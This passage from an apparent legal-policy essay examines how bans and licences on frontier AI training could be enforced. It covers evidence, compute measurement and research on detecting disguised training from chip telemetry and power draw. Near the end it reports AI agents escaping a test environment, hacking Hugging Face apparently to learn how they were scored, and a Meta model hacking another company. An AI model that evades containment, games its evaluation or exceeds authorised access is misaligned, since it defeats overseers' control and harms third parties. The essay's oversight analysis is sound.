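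Medical researchers may have little need for an exemption if the ban applies only to models above a size limit. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train, about a tenth of the limit in S. 5493 but above the 10^24 limit that MIRI has proposed. Some medical researchers also rely on the largest general-purpose models. An exemption by purpose wouldn't work for those, because the same model that answers questions about proteins also writes software for other users.

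### How a licence changes the prosecution's task

A licensing law is a ban with exceptions that people have to obtain in advance. To convict someone of unlicensed activity, the prosecution has to show that the activity took place and that the defendant had no licence, along with any mental element the statute requires.

Under a ban that exempted medical research, a company could wait until it was prosecuted to claim that its model was for drug discovery. Under a licensing law, it would have to make that claim in its application, before training started, and the agency could ask for evidence. If the company trained the model without a licence, the model's purpose would not matter. An official could tell the court that the register had no entry for the company.

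In England the defendant usually has to prove that he had a licence, which he can do by producing it. In *R v Edwards* (1975), the Court of Appeal upheld a man's conviction for selling alcohol without one, although the prosecution had offered no evidence that he lacked it. The High Court refused to extend this rule to the hunting exemptions, where a defendant might have had to prove what he was thinking.

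Suppliers can check a licence too. A cloud company can't tell whether a customer really intends to do medical research, but it can ask to see a licence before it rents out 25,000 chips.

A licence only helps if someone other than the developer grants it. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would originally have let developers decide, before training, whether a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". A State Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, and the governor vetoed the final bill in 2024. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, is closer to a licence. It forbids anyone to deploy an advanced AI system unless they comply with duties such as supplying information about its training and architecture, and it sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations.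 But a developer only has to comply with those duties, which is easier than winning an official's approval.

Licensing has some of the same enforcement problems as a ban. The legislature must still define which training runs need a licence, and the authorities must still find the unlicensed ones. If a licensed developer breaks a condition, for example by training for twice as long as the agency approved, investigators need much the same evidence as they would under a ban.

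### Nuclear licensing and S. 5493

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone in the United States to make, possess or use a nuclear reactor without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues these licences. In the traditional procedure, a company first applies for a construction permit and submits a preliminary safety analysis. NRC engineers review it, an independent committee of experts gives its opinion, and there is a public hearing. The company applies separately for an operating licence once the design is final. It can instead apply for a combined licence that covers both construction and operation. At each stage the company has to show that the plant meets the safety rules.

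After a plant opens, NRC inspectors work on the site, and the agency can suspend or revoke the licence. Wilfully operating a reactor without a licence is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The government has to prove that the operator broke the rule wilfully, but not that the reactor was unsafe.

The Act treats nuclear weapons differently. No private person can get a licence to make one. The government's own weapons programme is exempt from that ban, and the navy's reactors do not need NRC licences.

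S. 5493 also combines a ban with a licence. Its pause on advanced AI would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, Roll Call reported. A company could lose its authorisation as a penalty (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

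| | Atomic Energy Act | S. 5493 |
|---|---|---|
| No licence available | Private nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
| Legal only with permission | Nuclear reactors | Systems trained with 10^25 or more operations |
| Before building | Construction permit | Charter and submission of plans |
| Before use | Operating licence | Final approval |
| Outside advice | Committee of reactor safety experts | Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board |
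| Government's own work | Weapons programme and naval reactors exempt | No exemption in the sponsors' summary |

If the final approval applied only to public deployment, a company with a charter could use its finished model internally without a second check. That would be a serious gap in a bill that aims to stop AI from speeding up AI research, because developers do that research in-house.

### Would the licensing agency do its job?

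Large companies may welcome a licence because it keeps out smaller competitors. Critics suspected this motive when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to the US Senate in May 2023 and proposed an agency to license the most capable AI. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, says it spent more than $500 million to get its first design through review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI licence that expensive would be affordable for OpenAI but not for a start-up.

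Having only a few licensed developers would make supervision easier, but officials would deal with the same companies every day and might come to share their views. US nuclear regulation had a built-in conflict of interest until 1974, because one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then split the agency in two.

A new AI department would also know less about its subject than the NRC does. Nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor core will heat up if it loses its coolant, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate a model's abilities from its training plan. An expert advisory board wouldn't change that.

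Under a licensing law, though, the applicant is refused if the agency remains in doubt. In January 2022 the NRC refused an application from Oklo, a reactor start-up, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. The agency did not have to prove that the reactor was dangerous. If the AI department treated applications the same way, it might refuse nearly all of them, and licensing would in practice be a ban. A less confident department might believe whatever developers told it.

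Licensing can also be slow. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. If training methods improved threefold each year, a model would need only 1/81 as much computation after four years. By the time an agency approved a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer without a licence could train an equally capable model just below the limit of 10^25. The bill's sponsors may not mind the delay, since they want to slow AI down. But the department would have to keep lowering the limit while applicants waited, and companies would have more to gain from training in secret as the wait grew.

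The most serious short-term objection is that officials may grant licences too easily. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by 31 December. The NRC then let the plant run until mid-February. During the shutdown, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money.

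The president would choose the head of the AI department. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams). His administration has so far relied on a voluntary process, created by an executive order in June, that lets developers share models with the government before release (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Officials who shared his view could end the pause quickly and give a charter to every company that applied.

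An outright ban would not achieve much under such a government either, since the government could decline to prosecute. But after a change of government, a new attorney general could still prosecute a banned run that the previous one had ignored, usually up to five years after the run, but could hardly prosecute a company for a run that the department had licensed.

Congress could reduce this risk by writing the minimum conditions for a licence into the statute and letting outsiders challenge a licence in court. People who live near a planned reactor can already ask the NRC for a hearing. A dangerous model could harm people anywhere, so Congress would have to specify who may object.

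## How could a prosecutor prove that a banned training run took place?

Under a licensing law, prosecutors would not have to argue about a model's purpose, but they would still have to prove that the defendant carried out the training run. Suppose a country bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP without exemptions. Police suspect that a company trained a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 rented chips. The company says it used the chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers' questions.

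### The facts and the evidence for them

| Fact to prove | Main evidence | Likely reply from the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Cloud contract and bills, approvals, staff messages | A customer or another company used the account |
| What they ran | Training code, checkpoints, scheduler logs | The chips were doing inference |
| Where | Data centre records, electricity use | The work took place abroad |
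| When | Scheduler logs, dates of checkpoints | Most of the run took place before the ban |
| How large it was | Chip-hours billed, parameter and token counts | The total stayed below the limit |

A prosecutor could use the logs of a data centre's scheduler, the program that divides its chips among jobs. These logs normally record who submitted each job, how many chips it used, and when it started and stopped. Prosecutors could also use checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that engineers save regularly so that they don't lose weeks of work in a breakdown. Inference, or running a trained model, doesn't change the model's parameters, so a company that claimed to be doing only inference would struggle to explain a series of checkpoints with different parameters.

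An expert could also repeat part of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses re-running part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust. In a criminal case, the expert would load one checkpoint, feed it the data that the log lists next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. A close match would be strong evidence that the company trained this model on this data. The expert would need the code, the data and suitable chips. The match may not be exact, because chips differ in how they round numbers.

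Purchase records and electricity bills are weaker evidence than the company's logs. An invoice for 100,000 chips shows only that the company could have carried out the run, and an electricity bill shows only that the chips were busy. An engineer who worked on the run could explain how the records fit together. If the company has deleted its logs, the prosecution may have no case without her testimony.

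Where the training took place matters because a country's ban may not apply to work done elsewhere. Section 38 of ControlAI's draft of the UK bill requires "a substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps to take place in the UK. If the chips were in Norway and the engineers in London, the prosecution would rely on meetings and messages to show that enough of the work took place in the UK.

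Prosecutors have already dealt with large-scale misuse of cloud computing. In 2024 Charles Parks of Nebraska pleaded guilty to wire fraud after he obtained about $3.5 million of computing from two American cloud companies without paying and used it to mine cryptocurrency. The cloud companies were the victims, so they had a strong reason to study their records and hand them over. A cloud company has much less reason to investigate a valued customer, such as a frontier developer that pays its bills.

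Courts also have to decide whether computer records are reliable. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office relied on data from its faulty Horizon accounting system to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches, and many of them could not get the technical information they needed to challenge it. In a training case, the defendant would usually control the computers and understand them better than the prosecution, so the larger risk is that the defendant has altered the logs. Investigators should compare the logs with records that another company keeps, such as cloud bills.

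### How accurately can an expert measure a run?

An expert can estimate how much computation a run used from the model's design or from the hardware, and in the example both methods give a total at the limit. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so if the model used all of its trillion parameters on each of 16.7 trillion tokens, its training took about 10^26 FLOP. The 100,000 chips would have reached that total in about 29 days if each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

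The estimate from the model can be badly wrong if the expert knows only the model's total number of parameters, because many large models use only some of them on each token. If this one used a tenth of them, the total would be about 10^25 FLOP and the company would be innocent. The training code would show the actual fraction. There is a smaller uncertainty because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. The chips may then do about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, which raises the total by a third. The statute would have to specify whether repeated operations count, because including them could put a run that is exactly at the limit well above it.

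The main uncertainty in the hardware estimate is how much of the chips' maximum speed the company achieved. If the maximum is 10^15 operations per second, the figure of 4 × 10^14 corresponds to 40%. At 30%, the same 29 days of training would use 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50%, 1.25 × 10^26. A prosecutor who could prove only that the chips achieved at least 30% would need evidence of about 39 days of training to show a total of 10^26 FLOP.

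Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both methods in an annex, and developers must record which one they used and be accurate to within 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. That is accurate enough for deciding who has to file a report, but a criminal trial would require more certainty. If the limit were 10^26, an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 that could be 30% too high would be consistent with a true total of about 0.92 × 10^26 (1.2 / 1.3), and the court would have to acquit. The estimate would have to exceed 1.3 × 10^26 for the whole range to be above the limit.

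*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, suggests checking whether the two methods agree. Agreement is most convincing when the figures come from different sources, such as the developer's files for the token count and the cloud company's bills for the chip-hours. If the developer has edited a log that supplies both figures, the two methods will agree on a wrong result.

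Measurement error matters only near the limit. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a company that used 5 × 10^26 is over it even if the estimate is off by 30%. Prosecutors could ignore borderline cases, as British police usually ignore drivers who are only slightly over the speed limit. Developers would soon learn how much they could exceed the limit without being charged, so a legislature that wants to stop runs at 10^26 should probably set the limit somewhat lower.

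### Measuring chips from the outside

If a company has destroyed its records, or nobody has reason to seize them yet, investigators may have to work out from the outside what its chips are doing. Several research groups have tested whether this is possible. Most had international agreements in mind, but a domestic regulator could use the same tools.

One method uses readings the chips already produce, such as temperature, memory use and power draw. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest types of disguised work, which the software had not encountered before, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The method also works only if the operator cannot falsify the readings,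 which the researchers acknowledge would require protection built into the hardware.

Even 98.2% would not be enough to convict anyone, because the software also wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. If a data centre runs 1,000 lawful inference jobs and one forbidden training job, the software will raise about 30 false alarms and probably one correct one. Any single alarm would be a good reason to send an inspector, but it would have about a 97% chance of being false.

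Readings from a sensor outside the chip are harder to falsify. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and identified the type of work it was doing with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training. For three of them, a detector built to resist disguise caught at least 99% of the disguised training, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested.

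Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a chip drew during its operator's declared work, then used that recording as a reference for a monitor that flagged anything that didn't match. In one test the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of declared work. But if training was already going on during the reference recording, the monitor could miss later training without raising any alarm. Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters.

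Metering a whole building's power would be more practical for regulators than attaching a probe to each of 100,000 chips. In frontier training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that software could use this pattern to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. With the most effective disguise tested, the software still detected 87% of runs within a day. In a small test, that disguise also required 93% more computation to train an equally good model, which would make the violation larger under a law that limits compute.

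These figures come from simulated data, because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. They also point out that the meter detects a regular rhythm, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle could set it off. A developer allowed to do small training runs could easily attribute the signal to one of them.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that electricity use is a poor measure of computation, which makes it hard to prove the size of a training run from the power it consumed. On the Nvidia A100, an older chip, the most energy-intensive kind of operation used about 25 times as much energy as the least. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden operations equal to 116% of what the chip could have done in its declared number format during the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work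 may use a faster format. It fell to about 6% if investigators could also repeat the declared work and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions considered. Investigators can therefore learn much more from power readings if they have also seized the developer's code.

Spreading the computation over several sites or describing it as something else would weaken all of this evidence. Rahman and Tajdari point out that catching a run split among several cloud companies depends on each company recognising its own part.

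*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises existing policies for assuming that hardware controls are feasible without showing it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six ways to check compliance: security features in chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. But they expect that the three technical methods could be circumvented until research advances substantially, while the methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation. For the next few years, prosecutors will therefore probably get more evidence from cooperative engineers than from the technical methods.

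### Customer registers under section 12

A banned training run is easier to prove if the law requires companies to keep records that could serve as evidence before anyone suspects a crime. ControlAI's draft would partly do this by requiring designated compute suppliers to keep a register of their customers. In the example, the register would show the company's name and how much capacity it rented.

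The register might not show how large the run was. Section 4 defines compute as a capacity, and section 12 requires suppliers to record the "amount" they make available, but not how long they make it available. At the speed used earlier, 100,000 chips do about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a week and 10^26 in a month, so a prosecutor could not use a register without dates to distinguish a lawful run from one at the limit. The section also doesn't require anyone to keep scheduler logs. A useful duty would require suppliers to record chip-hours by customer and by job, and would specify how many years they must keep the records.

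A developer that owns its chips is a harder case. Section 12 covers anyone who "controls" compute in the UK, so the Home Secretary could designate the developer as a supplier. The developer would then have to report its total capacity, but its register of customers might be empty, because it supplies only itself.

The draft also lets officials use the information only to perform their functions under the Act or to investigate and prosecute offences under it. If officials learned from the register that a customer had smuggled its chips into the country, prosecutors could not use that information in a smuggling case.

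Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to a run, before training starts. A developer that planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have to file a plan, and if it then trained for an extra three weeks, the prosecution could show that plan to the court. Nobody would file a plan for a plainly illegal run. The US bill would have officials collect evidence throughout, since its new agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office.

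### Inspections and preservation notices

Section 25 of the UK draft would let the Home Secretary authorise "challenge inspections", in which inspectors could test AI systems, copy documents and demand explanations. They would not need to suspect an offence to visit a supplier with duties under section 12. The same exemption covers people with "monitoring obligations under section 13", but section 13 is about precautions in training and doesn't describe any of these as monitoring obligations. A developer could therefore argue that inspectors need reasonable suspicion before they visit it.

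The inspectors would have no power to force their way in or seize a computer. If a company turned them away without a reasonable excuse, it would commit an offence. The police could then apply for a search warrant, but by then the company would have had time to delete its records.

The secrecy of the tests could also make them hard to use as evidence. Inspectors can tell the company not to watch the tests, and the company is not allowed to keep the detailed results. The Home Secretary may disclose only general conclusions and must not reveal how the tests work. These rules make sense as a way to prevent developers from training their models to pass. But if the prosecution relies on a test that shows a model has become much better at hacking, the defence will ask for the questions, the scores and the error rate, and a judge is unlikely to let a jury convict someone based on a secret test.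 Prosecutors would need either a second test that they could disclose or a court procedure for showing the details to an independent expert.

Preservation notices under section 27, which forbid deleting data, are simpler. They can cover anything that "may be relevant" to an investigation, which is an easy condition to meet. They need to be issued early, because developers routinely delete old checkpoints. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model can take up more than ten terabytes, so saving one every hour for 29 days would produce about 700 checkpoints, totaling at least seven petabytes. The early checkpoints are important evidence because the prosecution may have to show how much the model improved.

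Officials can send a notice to a cloud company as well as to the developer, and they would be wise to send the cloud company's first. However, section 27 doesn't forbid the cloud company to warn its customer. A notice that forbids any change to a half-trained model could also stop the run, even if officials didn't intend that, unless it allows the developer to continue training on a copy.

Ignoring a preservation notice or intentionally concealing required records carries a maximum sentence of two years. The main offence carries up to life, so a guilty executive might prefer to delete everything. In England she would also risk a charge of perverting the course of justice, which also carries up to life, but the prosecution would have to prove that she intended to pervert the course of justice.

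The US Constitution would limit inspections of suppliers' records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. Congress could require cloud companies to keep a register of customers, but it would probably have to let the companies challenge a demand for the register before they could be punished for refusing.

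### Has anyone ever used a challenge inspection?

The term "challenge inspection" comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member state that suspects a violation can request an inspection of any site in another member state, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority if it considers the request frivolous or abusive. The accused state may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment or switching off computers.

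As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state did so even when Syria, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention since 2013, repeatedly used chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) said a request over the 2018 attack on Douma would be "uncharted territory".

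Instead of requesting challenge inspections, states asked the OPCW for special missions to Syria and elsewhere, which did not require one government to formally accuse another. A government that requests a challenge inspection also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused state may retaliate with a request of its own. Preparations are also incomplete. The OPCW reported that 51 of its 193 members had not named the airports or other entry points its inspectors should use, though the treaty requires them to.

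The power may still deter some violations, since a state can't be sure that nobody will ever use it. But the record suggests that inspections that depend on an accusation may not happen, while the OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections of declared sites. Inspecting a company would be easier for a British minister than accusing another country is for a government, but she might still hesitate to accuse a large investor. Regular visits that require no suspicion would spare her that decision. Section 25 allows such visits to designated suppliers but perhaps not to developers.

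### Presumptions and the presumption of innocence

Some facts are hard to prove even with complete records. Nobody has an accepted method for showing that a training run created a substantial risk of superintelligence, so section 8(2) of the UK draft has the court presume such a risk when the defendant's work is connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill such as hacking. Under section 8(3), failing to take a prescribed precaution is enough to establish reckless disregard "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", if the failure was connected with the risk.

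Suppose a developer didn't filter hacking manuals out of its training data, and its model became much better at breaking into networks. The prosecution would have to prove that the filter was missing, that the model improved, and that the two were connected. The presumptions in sections 8(2) and 8(3) would then supply the remaining elements of an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. But they don't help to prove that the training run took place or that the defendant carried it out.

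Section 8(3) imposes only an evidential burden, because it applies only if there is no evidence to the contrary. Section 8(2) does not include that condition, so a court could read it as a rule that the defendant can never rebut, as a full burden on the defendant to disprove the risk, or as another evidential burden.

The leading British case on these burdens is *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered two criminal laws. Peter Sheldrake had been in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit. The law gave him a defence if he proved he was not likely to drive. The Lords left the full burden of proof on him, partly because he knew best whether he was going to drive.

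The second law made it a crime to belong to a banned terrorist organisation, punishable by up to ten years in prison. A member had a defence if he proved that he joined before the ban and had taken no part in the organisation's activities since. By three votes to two, the Lords reduced this burden of proof to an evidential burden. Terrorist groups don't keep minutes of their meetings, so an innocent man might be unable to prove that he had done nothing and would then face a long sentence.

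Section 8(2) is closer to the terrorism case. A developer knows what it did, which is a reason to place the burden on it, but it can't measure the risk of superintelligence any better than the prosecution can. Because a life sentence is possible, British judges would probably require the developer only to point to some evidence that the risk was small, such as an independent test of the model. The prosecution would then have to prove the risk. The presumption would decide cases in which the developer offers no such evidence, and those are unlikely to involve large companies.

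In the United States, *In re Winship* (1970) held that due process requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Congress can tell jurors that they *may* infer one fact from another if the link is strong enough. For example, it might let them infer training if a company ran 100,000 chips for a month and kept no logs. But in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because jurors could have thought that they *had to* presume the defendant's intent. Section 8(2) tells the court what to presume, so it would be at serious risk in the United States.

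The EU's compute presumption is easier to defend because a developer that fails to rebut it faces extra regulatory duties, not a conviction. The rebuttal must be based on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by making it a crime not to keep records. For example, it could ban operating more than 10,000 AI chips for a week without keeping a log of the jobs. The prosecution would have to prove only the number of chips, the dates and the absence of a log, without asking the court to presume anything. The sentence would have to be much lower than for a banned run, since some of the people convicted would only have been careless with their records.

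### Can investigators make the company explain its records?

If inspectors found an unlabelled job on 100,000 chips, section 25 of the UK draft would let them demand an explanation, and refusing without a reasonable excuse would be a crime. The privilege against self-incrimination limits how prosecutors could use the answer.

Government inspectors legally forced Ernest Saunders, a former head of the brewing company Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors used the transcripts to help convict him. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this made his trial unfair. It distinguished forced answers from material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant.

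The UK draft lets prosecutors use information obtained under its inspection powers, and has no rule against using a person's forced answers to convict them. Parliament added such a rule to many other laws after *Saunders*, but even without one, a judge would probably exclude the answers. The scheduler logs, checkpoints and bills would still be admissible, because they existed before the inspectors asked for them.

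American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him, although prosecutors may not tell the jury that he personally produced them. Engineers and executives can still refuse to answer questions about their own conduct. Prosecutors can compel answers by granting immunity, but then they can't use those answers, or any evidence derived from them, against the person who gave them. So they would have to decide early whether they want an engineer as a defendant or as a witness.

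## What must be shown about the developer's state of mind?

For most serious crimes, the prosecution has to prove the defendant's state of mind as well as the act. A company's logs can prove that it trained a model, but they are poor evidence of what anyone there knew or wanted. State of mind is harder than usual to prove with AI, because a model can acquire an ability that nobody tried to give it.

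### One training run and five mental elements

Suppose a law forbids training a model that can break into computer networks without human help. A laboratory trains a general assistant without aiming for this ability. Before the training run, its safety team writes a forecast giving a 15% chance that the ability will appear. The head of research reads the forecast and approves the run. The chief executive also receives the forecast but never opens it. In the sixth week, testers find that the model can break into a practice network, and they email the head of research and the chief executive. The run continues for another two weeks.

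| The law requires | Head of research | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Knowledge | Guilty of continuing after week six, if he read the email | The same, if she read it |
| Recklessness | Guilty from the start, if a 15% risk was unreasonable | Not guilty before week six, unless she knew of the risk some other way |
| Negligence | Guilty, if a careful developer would have refused or taken more precautions | Probably guilty, since a careful executive would have read the forecast |
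| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty, if the offence covers people in her position |

A requirement of intention protects both of them for most of the run. English juries may find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain and he realised this (*R v Woollin*, 1998), but a 15% chance is far too low. After the sixth week the model has the ability, and a jury might decide that anyone who kept the run going intended to build a model that had it.

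Recklessness normally depends on whether the defendant was aware of the risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and expected the fire to burn out. It spread and did about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because a person is reckless only if he realises there is a risk. American criminal law usually requires awareness too. The chief executive therefore benefits from not having opened the forecast. The head of research read it, so he has to persuade a jury that the risk was worth taking.

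She would lose that benefit if she had avoided the forecast on purpose. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes this as wilful blindness, in which people avoid full knowledge because they suspect it would get them into more trouble. In the leading American case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that the company could be treated as having known of the patent. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An executive who missed the forecast because her inbox was full has done neither. Even one who ordered the safety team to stop sending forecasts might not meet the test, because 15% is hardly a high probability.

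### How the laws and bills define fault

Texas's HB 149 mostly requires intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime. The Act's ban on discrimination requires an intent to discriminate, and worse results for a protected group do not prove that intent on their own. Suppose an assistant learns from its users' ratings to push people into an illegal tax scheme by inventing a deadline. If nobody at the developer intended this, the developer has not broken the Texas law.

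The same assistant could break Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator who can prove the effect doesn't have to prove the objective. The article also requires the techniques to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, so the developer could argue that no person chose the false deadline. But the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, even if the provider didn't intend it. Intention still affects the size of the fine.

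Reason and Tom's Guide both report that the criminal penalties in S. 5493, the US superintelligence bill, extend to recklessness as well as intention. Tom's Guide adds that they would apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals". The summary released by Senator Sanders's office is less clear, since it describes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, and in American law an attempt normally requires intention. Recklessness would therefore probably not be enough to convict a developer of an attempt, though it could be enough for a completed violation.

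A developer charged with a reckless violation could not defend itself by saying it had never read the Act. In *United States v. International Minerals* (1971), a company was charged with "knowingly" violating a regulation by shipping acid without the required description on the shipping papers. The Supreme Court held that the company had to know what it was shipping, but not that the regulation existed. A court would probably ask what the developer realised about its model's abilities. S. 5493 also forbids possession, so if the laboratory in the example stopped the run in week six but kept the model, it would be knowingly possessing a forbidden system.

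ControlAI's draft of the UK bill punishes development that is either intentional or reckless. The laboratory did not design its run to improve hacking, so prosecutors would rely on recklessness. The draft defines recklessness broadly enough to cover people who never properly considered the risk. The chief executive therefore gains little from leaving the forecast unopened, because that is good evidence that she never properly considered it. Under section 10, a continuing offence counts again each day, so someone innocent in week five can become guilty in week six by letting the run continue.

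Section 9 of ControlAI's draft applies only to people who "intentionally" deploy or operate a superintelligent system. A British court would probably require proof that the defendant knew or believed the system was superintelligent, not just that he meant to switch it on. Suppose a British company downloads a superintelligent model that a foreign developer trained abroad, and runs it for thousands of customers without testing it. The foreign developer has committed no offence under the draft, because the training took place outside the UK. The British company hasn't developed anything, and it probably hasn't committed the deployment offence either, because it doesn't know what the model can do. A recklessness offence for deployment would cover this case, but it would also worry hospitals and small firms that can't test models themselves. Parliament could limit the offence to companies above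 a certain size.

### Would the law discourage safety testing?

The forecast is the best evidence against the head of research, because it proves that he knew of the risk. Under the UK draft, a court assessing recklessness must also consider any failure to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk". Prosecutors could use public statements too. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office has pointed to statements by major AI companies that they would pause development if their technology became difficult to operate safely. A company that had published such a statement could hardly claim that it was unaware of the danger.

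General awareness of danger doesn't prove awareness of the risk in a particular training run, though. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three young women in a Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Prosecutors had Ford's internal documents, but the judge excluded most of them because they concerned earlier versions of the car. An AI laboratory would raise the same objection if prosecutors offered forecasts about its previous model as evidence.

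Critics worry that companies will stop looking for dangers if prosecutors can use the results. Where recklessness requires awareness, a laboratory that tests its model and carries on is in a worse legal position than one that never tests. Juries may add to this disincentive. The economist Kip Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 people versions of a case about a dangerous car, and they did not treat the manufacturer more leniently for having weighed the risks in advance. A company might respond by sending every test through its lawyers so it can claim the results are privileged, or by telling its safety team to describe a risk as "low but not negligible" instead of 15%.

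Companies still have strong reasons to test. They can't sell a model to a bank without knowing roughly what it does, and a careful test that found little risk is excellent evidence for the defence. The legislature can also make it an offence not to test. ControlAI's draft would in effect do this, because a developer could hardly take all the required precautions without testing.

Under Texas's HB 149, a defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave. Read literally, this provision might protect even a company that found the problem and did nothing about it.

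ControlAI's self-reporting scheme for accidental breaches should also make testing less risky, but it could start up to three months after the offences take effect. Under the draft bill, the offences would come into force three months after it became law, while the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the scheme. A developer that reported an accident before the scheme started could be prosecuted on the basis of its own report.

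The discouraging effect is probably small for tests of what a model can do, since developers need those for business reasons. It is likely larger for written forecasts like the one in the example, because no customer asks for them and they are the evidence a prosecutor would most want to find.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the example, somebody decided to keep training, but an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) may break the law without anyone having made a comparable decision. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect agents to become increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if a person did them, and argue for designing agents to obey the law.

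OpenAI's agents showed the problem in July 2026, when they escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the breach, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how their test was being scored. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing error gave the model internet access.

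If an OpenAI engineer had personally broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had an ordinary hacking case. The main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Even its offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. The British and Australian offences of unauthorised access require the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. As far as anyone has shown, no OpenAI employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems or knew in time that they were doing so.

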